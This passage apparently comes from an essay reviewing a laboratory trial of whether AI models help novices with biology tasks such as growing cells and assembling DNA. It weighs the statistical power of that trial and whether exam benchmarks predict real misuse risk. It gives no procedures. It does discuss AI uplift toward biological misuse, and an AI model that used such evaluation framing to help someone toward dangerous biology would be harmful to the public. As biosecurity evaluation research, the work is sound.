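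The main outcome was success at three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus. Only nine people succeeded, which is too few to draw firm conclusions. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of success rates is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

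Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on that task, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

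The upper limit of 2.62 suggests that AI helped less in the laboratory than on questions and computer tasks, where the increase was 3.4-fold. Part of this difference comes from how risk ratios are calculated. When 55.3% of people succeed without AI, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8, even if everyone succeeds with AI.

People in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. On DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI sent their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

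Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to systems with extra tools. Participants used general-purpose models, and an agent with reliable software for working with DNA sequences could have prevented some of the errors. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much a workflow improves performance, which is what agent benchmarks mainly measure.

### Why a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient

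Better knowledge may have little effect if another step holds people back. Suppose a project has two steps. Half of novices get the planning right, and a tenth of those manage the physical work, so 5% finish. An AI that raises planning success from 50% to 90% would look impressive on an exam, but only 9% of novices would finish the project.

That increase would also be hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

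n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.05)² ≈ 635

The trial by Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77 people. A null result from a trial of that size does not rule out an effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

People can also get more help without any change in exam scores. Lee and Rondinelli's agent completed far more calculations successfully when it had a troubleshooting guide, even though the model was the same. An interface that better shows a novice what healthy cells look like could help in the laboratory without raising scores on text questions. Automated laboratories such as AutoDNA could remove some of the physical work, but AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA and don't show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

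### Early warning or poor proxy

The best argument for exams as an early warning is that they can measure improvements in the accuracy of AI advice before anyone enters a laboratory. Wrong advice was one of the things that held novices back in the laboratory trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In their comparison, 2026 models advised more accurately, including on which DNA fragments to use and how to join them.

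Physical skill may also be a weaker barrier than many people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be much harder. Exams are also fast, and a developer deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait for a trial like this one. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the results appeared about six months after the trial ended.

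Forecasters and experts made poor predictions of how novices would perform in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. By then, models were already beating virologists on exam questions. If informed people can't use those scores to predict accurately what novices will do, officials should be careful about treating a particular score as the threshold for danger.

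A high exam score may overstate how much an agent would help a novice, who still has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the work by hand. A low score may be falsely reassuring if the evaluator left out tools that a user would have.

Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models could test the two readings. If participants mainly lacked accurate advice, more of them should now complete the DNA assembly task, where the older models made many mistakes. If handling, demonstration and judgement matter more, completion should stay low despite the better advice. A third group using an agent with sequence-analysis tools would show what the workflow adds, provided the trial is large enough to detect it.
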